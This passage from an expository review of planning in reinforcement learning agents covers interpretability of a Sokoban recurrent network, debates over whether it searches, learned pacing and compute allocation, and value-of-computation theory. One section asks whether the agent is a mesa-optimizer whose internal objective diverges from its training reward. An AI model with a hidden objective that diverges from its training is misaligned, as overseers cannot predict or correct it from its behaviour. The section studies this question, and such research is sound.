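Resetting path channels did about four times as much damage as resetting the same number of other channels. The 10.5% drop is still too large to ignore, and the researchers suspect that some of the unexplained channels hold heuristics for difficult levels.

They also edited the channels directly to change the agent's action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and edits to the agent channels 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the best-case probe edits of 2024. The probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

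The DRC carries its plan mainly in the layers' output h, which it processes afresh at every tick, rather than in the memory c, where the design of an LSTM would suggest the plan persists. Replacing h with its average value left the network unable to solve a single level. Doing the same to c lowered performance by 21.3%, and doing it to the gate f, which preserves c, lowered performance by only 2.7%.

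### Growing a route from both ends

When a level begins, the network's encoder, which reads the board, starts short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Kernels then extend these segments. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how a square's neighbours affect its next activation.

These kernels encode how a push moves a box. Pushing a box down moves it to the square below, so a forward kernel extends the route by activating the box-down channel on that square. A backward kernel extends the route in the other direction. If the plan is to push a box down from some square, the box may have come from the square above, so the kernel activates box-down there. Other kernels add turns, for instance from the box-down channel to the box-right channel. The weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning, so a segment usually runs straight until it reaches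 a target or an obstacle.

A kernel can extend a route by only one square at a time. Growing the route from both ends halves the time needed, so a box and a target 12 squares apart can be connected after about six extensions from each end. The network also uses several layers to extend routes. On a 20×20 board, routes grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps.

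The agent's path follows from the boxes' routes. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so an agent-down channel copies the box-down channel shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have extension kernels, which build the path from the agent to the box. Another group of channels extracts the move planned for the agent's current square, and the agent makes that move. The encoder then detects the new positions and cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

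### One box and two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a level in which the target is below and to the right of a single box. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally good. The choice unfolds over the first eight ticks:

1. By the second tick, the encoder has made the beginnings of both routes visible. On the box's square, the down and right channels are about equally active.
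2. From the second tick to the eighth, the kernels extend the segments from the box and the target, first in straight lines and then around corners.
3. At the sixth tick, the down channel wins on the box's square and suppresses the right channel.
4. The extension kernels spread this choice along the route, which stabilises the plan to go down first.

The third stage relies on a mechanism the researchers call winner-takes-all. On each square, every short-term direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. As a simplified example, suppose that at each tick the leading direction gains half of its lead and its rival loses the same amount. If down starts at 0.55 and right at 0.50, they move to 0.575 and 0.475, then to 0.625 and 0.425. After four ticks they are at 0.925 and 0.125, so the lead has grown from 0.05 to 0.8.

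When the down and right routes are equally good, the network chooses down because its weights make the down channel strengthen itself slightly more than the right channel does. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

This mechanism appears early in training. The relevant weights were near zero for the first 10 million steps but showed the winner-takes-all pattern by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most of the networks showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The algorithm is therefore not specific to one training run, though all these networks share the same design and play the same game.

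### Backing out of a dead end

Choosing the strongest direction on each square can lead a route into a wall. On a larger board, Taufeeque and colleagues followed a route that the network was building backwards from a target. At a junction, the route could continue straight up or turn left. The weights for going straight are larger, so the route went up, reached a wall, turned, and ran into another wall.

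The network places negative activations on walls, and the kernels that extend a route also carry negative activations along it. These spread back from the second wall along the failed route and weakened it as far as the junction. The other direction could then become stronger than the failed one, and the new route connected with the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

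They repeated this test on 512 levels, using moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Forcing the neighbour's activation to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative activations in those channels also have other uses, such as the competition between directions.

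### Routes that fade with distance

The method has trouble with long routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues built square zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes through successive vertical lanes to reach the targets. A person would find these levels tedious but simple. The network solved them up to 15×15 and failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

The later analysis found that this happens because a route's activation fades as the route grows, and on large boards it disappears after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on boards of 10×10 squares, including the outer walls, so training never required its kernels to extend a route much further.

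When the weights that update the network's state were multiplied by 1.2, the network could solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, which the original network could solve at 20×20 but not at 30×30. But with a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack.

A rough calculation shows why the factor can be neither too small nor too large. If each extension passes on 80% of the activation, only 3.5% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% after the same distance. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activation grows with distance and wrong routes no longer fade. The real network is more complicated, but it has the same trade-off between extending good routes far enough and letting bad ones fade.

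The DRC has learned the right rule for extending a path, but it applies the rule with a strength suited to small boards, so the rule can become less effective on long routes. A conventional search algorithm can run out of time or memory on a long route, but its rules work the same way at any length.

### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues concluded from decoded plans that their own DRC(3,3) performs something like parallel bidirectional search. In their examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several grew at once. The agent also revised routes and reassigned boxes to different targets, which they interpreted as signs that it evaluates its plans. They suggested that searching in both directions may explain why the DRC rivals networks built to search only forwards.

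In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, though with low confidence. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The DRC clearly had a plan, but the researchers found no alternative plans represented at the same time and no mechanism for choosing between plans.

To look for the values of plans, the researchers used probes that predicted the network's own estimate of its return. A probe on the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate. Probes on single squares explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and the researchers found no sign that these probes captured the values of different plans. A probe that received only averages over the board did almost as well as the whole-board probe. The network may therefore estimate its return largely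 by counting the squares the agent plans to step on.

The other evidence was the weak relation between thinking time and the effort A* needed. This is weak evidence about whether the DRC searches, because A* examines arrangements of all the boxes together, while the DRC plans a route for each box separately. The value probe was also a narrow test, because it could detect only expected returns, and a network could rank routes by some other quantity.

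The 2025 analysis of the same network found what the 2024 study had missed. In the two-route level, both routes are active at once, and the winner-takes-all mechanism chooses between them by the strength of their activations. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm and argue that the DRC has a counterpart for each, although the match is loose in places:

| Component | MuZero | DRC(3,3) |
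|---|---|---|
| State | One hidden state for the whole position | Separate routes for each box, spread over the squares |
| Transition model | Dynamics function | Extension kernels and negative activations at walls |
| What to explore next | pUCT rule | Straight lines before turns, plus unexplained heuristics |
| Value | Average of predicted rewards and cached values | Strength of path activations |

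The first row matters most for the dispute. MuZero's search can compare two complete futures of the board, but the known mechanisms of the DRC determine the plan one square and one box at a time. A Sokoban plan also needs routes for the boxes that are compatible with each other. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent puts a box on a target, removes it to put a second box there, and then swaps the two indefinitely. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem from 1973 that planners fail to solve if they handle each subgoal separately. An agent that compared complete plans would detect that two boxes can't share a target.

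But such failures are rare. The agent usually handles dependencies between boxes, and sometimes it works on one box, switches to another and returns to the first to save steps. The researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

The DRC generates alternative routes for a single box, abandons blocked ones and selects one, which is a limited form of explicit search. The evidence doesn't show that it searches over complete solutions this way. The published abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the algorithm "planning-like" and says that the kernels represent part of a transition model, which is suitably cautious wording.

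### A value that leaves out the cost of steps

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to action values. Targets produce positive activations and walls produce negative ones. Both spread along a route, and the network prefers the direction with the highest total. But an action value estimated from the training reward would also be lower for longer routes, because this agent lost 0.1 reward for every step and later rewards counted for less.

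The path activations don't encode a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route usually connects the box to the target first. Once a route connects them, its activations become strong and suppress those of other routes.

To separate the effect of a route's length from that of how quickly the network completes it, the researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes in its memory, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the 13-square route because the kernels for straight lines brought that route to the target with a higher activation. When the long route started three squares short and the short route two, the network chose the short route.

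The training reward clearly favours the short route. If this is the last box and each square takes one push, with a discount factor of 0.97 the short route is worth about 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. The real difference also depends on how many turns each route has, because the agent must walk around the box to push it in a new direction. A preference for straight lines therefore saves some steps, but the network's ranking still changed with a head start of one square, even though the head start doesn't affect the reward.

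The network's value output accounts for the penalty for each step, probably by counting the squares in the plan. So the DRC seems to have two different values: an estimate of return that includes the plan's length, and a set of activations that chooses the route without using length. The estimate of return has little direct influence on the choice of route.

On ordinary levels the mismatch is harmless, because a shorter route nearly always connects sooner. It took an artificial starting state to reveal it.

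### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim more broadly that the DRC proves the existence of mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that earn a high return. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

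Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very effectively but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the optimizing. Likewise, the Sokoban agent's high scores are no evidence that it is an optimizer.

In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. They say they found "sort of a value function" and call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, which is easy to accept under this loose definition.

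But a loose definition also includes very simple systems. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier project at FAR AI, the research group behind the Sokoban studies, in which a network solves mazes by marking dead ends until only the correct path remains. According to the post, this network is technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points in a maze, but its range of goals is too narrow to tell researchers much about more capable learned optimizers. The DRC can do more, because it handles several boxes and chooses between open routes, but its known mechanisms still serve only one kind of goal, connecting boxes to targets.

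The requirement of an explicitly represented objective is harder to meet. An objective function should give a plan the same score however the system came to consider it. The DRC's path activations don't do this, because the ranking of the same two routes reversed when one had a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's effective value as an equilibrium rather than a stored quantity. The activations reflect how far the competition between routes has progressed as well as how good the routes are.

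The network represents the targets and walls needed to define an objective, which could be to connect every box to a target by an open route. The competition between routes would then be an imperfect way of pursuing that objective. But the objective is hard to separate from the search, because the same kernels extend routes and spread the positive and negative activations that evaluate them. A cleaner test would be to change the goal inside the network, for example by making one target undesirable, and see whether the rest of the algorithm finds good plans for the new goal.

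The comparison with the training reward is informative even if the label is too strong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Someone watching the DRC on ordinary levels would infer that it avoids long routes because steps are penalised. But the network's choice depends on which route connects first and how strongly, so in the level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, the observer would wrongly predict that it takes the shorter one.

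## Whether agents learn when to think

MuZero runs the same number of simulations before every move, even when only one move makes sense. An agent that varied this number could play better with the same total, provided it could recognise which moves need more simulations. *AlphaDefect* uses a handwritten rule that makes its agent search only when its cached policy is uncertain. Other agents learn during training when to think, and the Sokoban agents did so without any mechanism designed for it.

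### Walking in circles

The DRC(3,3) agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has no waiting action in its version of Sokoban, but it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. The researchers call this pacing. They propose that training encourages it, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1, because a loop gives the network more ticks to work on its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

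Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level. To find out whether the agent paces when its plan is poor, Taufeeque and colleagues used their probe for box directions on hard levels. They paired each step in a loop with a step outside any loop, at the same point in a randomly chosen episode:

| Measure | In loops | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the decoded plan (F1), at the start of a loop or outside loops | 51.1% | 68.1% |
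| Gain in accuracy per step, in points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The low accuracy at the start of loops suggests that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve. In both groups, each step closes about 2% of the remaining gap to full accuracy (0.96 of 48.9 points and 0.60 of 31.9). Relative to that gap, the plan therefore seems to improve about as fast during pacing as at other times.

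Interventions provide better evidence that the agent paces to gain time. When the researchers forced six thinking steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. The rest may be accidents. The researchers also made the agent stand still for N steps when it was about to walk an N-step loop. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, which is the typical length of a whole solution on ordinary levels, so in those levels the loop mattered only for the time it gave the agent.

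Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new networks with a waiting action. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often the agents waited instead of walking in loops, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or looping stayed about the same or fell slightly. If the agents had waited only because the penalty was smaller, the total should have risen.

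Halving the penalty for waiting didn't lead the agents to think for longer, which is a little surprising. One reason may be that waiting also delays every later reward, whatever the penalty. Another may be that more thinking time stops helping, as it did after about six steps in the experiments that forced agents to think.

### The price of six steps

The rewards in Taufeeque and colleagues' version of Sokoban allow a rough estimate of whether pausing to think increases an agent's total reward. Six steps of forced thinking raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. Finishing a level earns a bonus of 10, so the higher success rate adds about 0.5 (0.047 × 10) to the expected reward, slightly less than the 0.6 penalty for six steps.

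But an agent that fails also keeps losing reward with each step until the time limit. Suppose that a successful attempt takes 40 steps, while a failed one lasts all 120 and leaves one box off its target. Success then avoids 80 step penalties, worth 8 in total, and earns 1 more for the last box. The difference in reward between success and failure is therefore 19 instead of 10, and the 4.7 percentage points are worth about 0.9.

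The agent's training record gives a similar figure. Between 100 million and two billion training steps, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose from 47.9% to 76.6% and its average return rose from −0.98 to 4.52. Return therefore rose by 0.19 for each percentage point of success, or 0.9 for 4.7 points.

These sums ignore the discount factor of 0.97 that the agent trained with. Discounting makes a pause look much worse, because the agent pays for it immediately and finishes the level much later:

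| Quantity | Without discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of six steps at the start | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Success instead of failure | 19 | 4.15 |
| Value of 4.7 points more success | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Rise in success needed to cover the cost | 3.2 points | 13.4 points |

By the standard used in training, then, pausing for six steps on every medium-difficulty level would not be worthwhile, though it could be on selected levels. When given six thinking steps, the agent solved 29% of the levels it had previously failed, well above the 13.4 points needed. Pacing is therefore useful only if the agent can tell roughly which levels need it, and the low accuracy of its plans at the start of loops suggests that it can.

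This is only an illustration. It assumes that the pause doesn't shorten the rest of the solution, and it leaves out the loss from delaying the rewards for the other boxes. It also treats the 4.7 points as the benefit of six extra steps, but the agent already paced on some levels without being forced to wait, so the benefit over an agent that never paused could be larger.

### Why learning would produce thinking

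The DRC's training does not reward thinking for its own sake. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analysed when this kind of training will lead an agent to think anyway. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, and give the agent a thought state τ. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes the thought state to τ′, earns no reward and leaves the environment unchanged. Its only drawback is that it delays all later rewards by one step.

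Let v be the value of the current policy. The agent's options in state s are worth

action a: r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′, τ)]

thought c: γ v(s, τ′)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. Learning favours a thought only if the policy does better from the new thought state, by enough to make up for the delay. Suppose that γ is 0.97 and the best action is worth 5. One thought would lead to behaviour worth 5.3, and a second to behaviour worth 5.4. The first thought is worth 0.97 × 5.3, or about 5.14, so the agent should think. The second is worth about 5.24, which is less than the 5.3 it could get by acting, so it should stop after one.

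Hanna and Corrado also prove that an optimal policy never thinks. Taking k thoughts before a good action multiplies the value of that action by γᵏ, so a policy that takes the action immediately is better. The proof assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent can always reach a positive one. If rewards could be negative, an agent could think just to delay a penalty.

Thinking can therefore be a stage in learning. In one example, an agent has to reach a goal in a corridor of ten positions. In its first thought state it walks away from the goal, and in its second it walks towards it. After one round of policy improvement, the agent switches to the second thought state before it walks. After four rounds, it no longer thinks when it is near the goal. After ten, it never thinks, and walking towards the goal is now part of its cached policy.

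By this argument the DRC should eventually stop pacing, but it still paced after two billion training steps. The proof assumes that the agent can change its action in one state without affecting any other, as it could if its policy were stored in a table. A network of 1.29 million parameters can't store a separate answer for every Sokoban board, so it may always have to work some of them out. Hanna and Corrado suggest studying limited capacity in future work.

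Their analysis also implies that an agent must already have some useful behaviour that its thoughts can trigger. They tested this on a 5×5 grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that walked to one of two opposite corners, depending on which of two signals it had last produced. The new task was to visit both corners in order, with a reward only at the end. The signals did not affect the grid.

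A pretrained agent that could produce the signals learned the task much faster than one that couldn't, and agents without pretraining learned nothing. The successful agent gave one signal, walked to the first corner, gave the other signal and walked to the second. The pretrained agent without signals eventually learned the task too, because a few steps towards a corner made the network continue in that direction. This agent used ordinary moves to change its own internal state, much as the DRC does when it paces.

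Hanna and Corrado also tested language models on sums of five four-digit numbers. They added the correct partial sums to the prompt, which left only one addition to do. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 5% to 96%, and all eleven models improved. The result shows that good intermediate steps help these models, but not that the models would produce such steps on their own.

### Agents that control their own search

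An agent with a separate model can learn to control its search directly. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early example, an agent that imagined a variable number of steps before each action and was trained on both rewards and a penalty for computation.

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) applied the idea to harder environments but fixed the amount of search. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps in a learned model. At each step it chooses an action to try and whether to go back to the real position and start another branch. It sees a summary of the results, such as the average and best predicted return after each action, and then chooses its real move. An ordinary model-free algorithm trains all these choices on the rewards from the real game.

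After 50 million steps of Sokoban, Thinker solved about 95% of levels, compared with 57% for the same algorithm without the model. It learned to abandon a branch once it had made an irreversible mistake there, which MCTS has no rule for. Training with nine imagined steps per move worked as well as training with 19. But imagined steps carry no penalty, and Chung and colleagues adjusted the discount factor so that these steps don't reduce the value of later rewards. The agent can learn how to search, but it has no incentive to use fewer imagined steps and no way to stop early.

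Wang's *Dynamic Thinker* added the option to end search at any point and a small penalty λ for every step of search. Wang tested the agent on a packing problem, in which it picks from nine items to fit the most value into a knapsack of limited capacity. A perfect solution scores 1, and some versions add a bonus of 1 or 2 for finding it. The table compares Dynamic Thinker with whichever fixed search length scored best at each penalty, after subtracting the search penalty from all scores.

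| Bonus | Penalty λ | Score, dynamic | Score, best fixed | Search per move, dynamic | Search per move, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 4.5 | 9 |
| None | 0.002 | 0.933 | 0.900 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 1.839 | 6.9 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 1.600 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 2.767 | 19.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 2.789 | 2.731 | 9.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 2.108 | 2.389 | 7.3 | 9 |

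Dynamic Thinker won in 18 of the 23 settings tested. Without a bonus, its advantage comes mainly from searching less. At a penalty of 0.002, the best fixed agent lost about 0.064 per episode to search penalties and Dynamic Thinker about 0.021, a difference of 0.043. Dynamic Thinker's score was only 0.033 higher, so it must have packed slightly worse.

It failed mostly at the extremes. With a penalty of 0.008 and a bonus for perfect solutions, it searched too little and missed the bonus too often. With a bonus of 2 and little or no penalty, it searched close to the maximum but still did worse than the fixed agent. Learning when to stop is evidently harder than learning to search for a fixed time.

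The agent also timed its search differently depending on the bonus. Without a bonus, it typically made its first choice with no search and searched more as the knapsack filled. With a bonus of 2, it often used the maximum of 20 steps on the first item, because a wrong first choice could make a perfect solution impossible.

### Thinking while the game runs

In these experiments, the researchers chose the penalty for thinking. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let the environment determine it in *Finding the Time to Think*, where the game continues while the agent searches. They froze a trained AlphaZero-style agent and trained a small second network, the gate, to choose how long each search should last.

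In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chooses between one and four frames of search, with 32 simulations per frame. During a longer search, the cached policy keeps playing until the agent makes the planned move on the last frame. The search accounts for the cached policy's moves in the meantime. In Hex and Go, the board doesn't change during a search, but each simulation uses up time on the player's clock, and a player that runs out of time must play from its cached policy.

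| Game | Best fixed budget | Score, fixed | Score, learned budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Scores in Hex and Go are average results against the other strategies, where a win counts as 1. The gate also beat hand-written time-management rules, the best of which scored 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go. In the other three games, every budget uses the same number of simulations per frame, so the gate's advantage comes from when the agent searches, not from more computation.

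In Tetris, the gate reacted quickly when the board was almost empty and usually planned for two or four frames when it was crowded. The gate never chose three frames, even though three was the best fixed budget, presumably because three is a compromise between easy and difficult boards. In Pac-Man, the gate chose the shortest search when a ghost was close and the longest when the ghosts were far away. A nearby ghost makes the next move more important but leaves no time for a longer search.

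When Muppidi and colleagues ran the game and the planner on separate processors in real time, the scores stayed close to those in simulation. The method needs an exact simulator because the search has to predict the game's state when the planned move arrives. An agent with a learned model would have to deal with prediction errors as well as the delay.

Planning too often can hurt performance even when the game pauses while the agent thinks. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, had a language model write plans at fixed intervals in two environments, a survival game and a search through a graph. In both, it did best at intermediate intervals and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the graph search, planning at every step led to the most backtracking, which suggests that the agent kept dropping one plan for another.

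### Choosing between reacting and planning

The gate in *Finding the Time to Think* always runs at least a short search. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained an agent that can also skip planning. At each decision, it either takes one action from a cached policy or calls a planner for a short, medium or long sequence of actions. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit per planned action, so a ten-action plan takes 15 units to make and carry out. The goal is to finish as quickly as possible.

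The cached policy had learned only half of the tasks in each environment. The agent that chooses between reacting and planning observes the distance to the goal, its own recent choices and a measure of how uncertain the cached policy is, but not the task itself. The table gives the average time each strategy took, so lower is better.

| Environment | Learned choice | Cached policy only | Best fixed plan length |
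|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The learned choice did best in every task, by a wide margin in box pushing (a small version of Sokoban) and with the robot arm, but only slightly in navigation. The uncertainty measure was especially important in box pushing, where removing it raised the average time from 24.3 to 73.9. The agent needs to detect when its cached policy is unreliable, particularly where a wrong push can't be undone. Planning was also an unusually dependable alternative to that policy, because the planner used an exact model.

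When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the agent relied more on its cached policy, even in some situations where that policy chose worse actions. In a final experiment, the cached policy kept learning from the planner's solutions in three of the environments. As the policy's uncertainty fell, the agent gradually stopped planning. The set of tasks was small, so the agent could store the planner's solutions and save the time of recomputing them.

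## When relying on cached values is justified

The agents that learned when to plan did so by trial and error, but the trade-off behind their choices can be written in one line. An agent should plan when

p × G > c

where p is the chance that planning changes the action, G is the average improvement when it does, and c is the cost of planning. If planning only confirms the action the agent would have taken anyway, the agent pays c and gains nothing. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, makes the same point: computations are valuable only "through the alteration of actions".

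Suppose a commuter needs two minutes to check whether a bridge is closed. If the bridge closes one day in 200 and knowing in advance saves 40 minutes on those days, the check saves 0.2 minutes on average, so the commuter should skip it. After a flood, when the bridge closes one day in ten, the check saves four minutes on average and is worth doing.

### Estimating the benefit before planning

The agent has to estimate p and G without planning. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) proposes a way to do this in a model of animal behaviour. The agent in the model stores a cached value for each action and a measure of that value's uncertainty. It plans only if the expected benefit exceeds the reward it would lose through delay. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per second and planning takes 0.2 seconds,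 it loses 0.1 by planning.

In the simplest case, the agent's preferred action is worth exactly 5 and planning would reveal the true value of one alternative. Let σ be the standard deviation of the alternative's cached value, and let x be the gap between the two cached values divided by σ. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, then

p = Φ(−x)

p × G = σ [φ(x) − x Φ(−x)]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution.

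| Alternative | Cached value | σ | p | G | p × G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse, uncertain | 4 | 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Slightly worse, well known | 4 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| Much worse, uncertain | 0 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| Equally good, well known | 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If planning carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should plan in the first and last cases and rely on its cached values in the other two.

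The first two rows show why relying on cached values is usually sound in familiar states and after training has converged. Experience shrinks σ, and with it the chance that planning will change the action. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, apply this reasoning to each extension of a search tree. Their agent extends the tree only while the expected gain justifies the extra computation, so its searches get shallower as its cached values improve. The last row is an exception because even a small uncertainty leaves the choice open when two options are almost equally good. Keramati and colleagues use this to explain why animals that choose between two equally valuable rewards stay sensitive to changes in those rewards even after long training.

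G is small when a move can be reversed. With the rewards that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, a finishing bonus 20 steps away is worth about 5.4. A step in the wrong direction delays the bonus by two steps and reduces the return by about 0.33, while pushing the last box into a corner loses all 5.4. If planning carries a penalty of 0.1 and always prevents the mistake, it is worthwhile before a step only if the chance of a mistake is above 30%, but it is worthwhile before a push if the chance is above 2%.

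Human chess players seem to follow the rule, at least roughly. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane et al., 2025) analysed more than 12 million games. For each position, it compared the chess engine Stockfish's top move after a very shallow search with its top move after a deep one. The benefit of computation is the difference in winning probability between the two moves, which is zero if they are the same. In games with ten minutes per player, the average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds as the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit. Players also thought longer in positions where the two searches agreed but the players could not have known this in advance, as expected if they act on an estimate of the benefit.

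Someone predicting an agent's moves also has to decide whether to use its cached policy as the forecast. If planning changes 3% of the agent's moves, the cached policy predicts a single move correctly 97% of the time, but it predicts 50 consecutive moves all correctly only about 22% of the time, if the changes are independent. An agent that plans well also changes its moves mainly where G is large, so the forecast tends to fail on the moves that matter most.

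### When the agent misses a change

Keramati and colleagues designed their model partly to explain a classic finding about habits. An animal learns to perform an action for a reward such as food, and researchers then make the food unpleasant. After moderate training, the animal performs the action less, but after extensive training it continues as before, at least while no food arrives to correct its behavior. In the model, long training makes the cached values so certain that planning no longer seems worthwhile, and the animal's knowledge that the food is now unpleasant then has no effect on its choice.

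The agent estimates the benefit of planning from the same cached values that planning would correct, so the estimate can be wrong. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge one such case. If new information reaches only the planning system, for example through spoken instructions, the cached values and the estimated benefit stay the same, so the agent relies on its cache when it should plan.

An agent therefore needs some sign that its cached values are out of date. In Labiosa and Hanna's experiments, a measure of the policy's uncertainty provided that sign. The AlphaZero agents in Tamassia and Böhmer's altered mazes had no such sign because their network received only coordinates as input.

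The rule also assumes that planning improves the action on average. But G can be negative if the plan relies on inaccurate values, as happened when Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search.

### A key to an empty chest

Even an agent that decides to plan may not correct an outdated value. A search that stops after d steps estimates the value of a plan as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_(d−1) + γᵈV(s_d)

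where V(s_d) is the cached value of the state at the end. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this method "plan-until-habit". The search replaces cached values with predicted rewards for the first d steps only.

Discounting reduces an error in the final value, but often not by much. With γ = 0.97, a five-step search still passes on 86% of the error. To correct an outdated value, a search usually has to reach the event that the value gets wrong.

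Suppose an agent stands between two one-way corridors. In the left corridor, it picks up a key on its second step and opens a chest on its sixth. In the right corridor, it picks up a coin worth 3 on its second step. Opening the chest or taking the coin ends the level. The key gives no reward, but the chest contained a reward of 10 throughout training, so every state on the way to it has a high cached value. Now the chest is empty, but the agent still has its old cached values.

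| Search depth | Chest in the agent's model | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 steps | Empty | 8.59 | 2.91 | Key |
| 6 steps or more | Empty | 0 | 2.91 | Coin |
| 6 steps or more | Full | 8.59 | 2.91 | Key |

A three-step search, for example, predicts no rewards in the left corridor and ends in a state with a cached value of 0.97² × 10, or about 9.41. Discounting this by three steps gives 8.59, the same value the agent would have used without searching. Every search of up to five steps gives this result. A six-step search includes opening the chest, so the value falls to zero if the model correctly predicts that the chest is empty. If the agent learned its model from full chests and can't observe the change, searching further doesn't help.

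The problem is worse without one-way corridors. If the agent could stand still, it could plan to walk up to the chest and wait there without opening it. This plan ends in a state with a cached value of 10, however long the wait. A search that picks the plan with the highest value would prefer waiting to taking the coin at every depth from 6 to 40 steps. Beyond that, discounting would bring the value of waiting below the coin's 2.91. The AlphaZero agents in altered mazes had a similar problem when they repeatedly planned to walk into a closed opening.

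People make a comparable mistake when they are short of time. Keramati and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a task in which people made two choices in a row. The first led to one of two middle states, and the second led from there to one of four end states. One end state contained a reward, which stayed there for a few rounds. Each choice usually led to one particular state, but 30% of the time it led to another.

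Someone who plans both steps makes the first choice most likely to lead back to the rewarded end state. Someone who plans one step and then uses cached values returns to the middle state that came before the last reward, even if only an unlikely transition led from there to the reward. Both groups of 15 people mixed these strategies, but the group with 0.7 seconds per choice relied more on one-step planning than the group with two seconds.

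### Keys and chests in a trained agent

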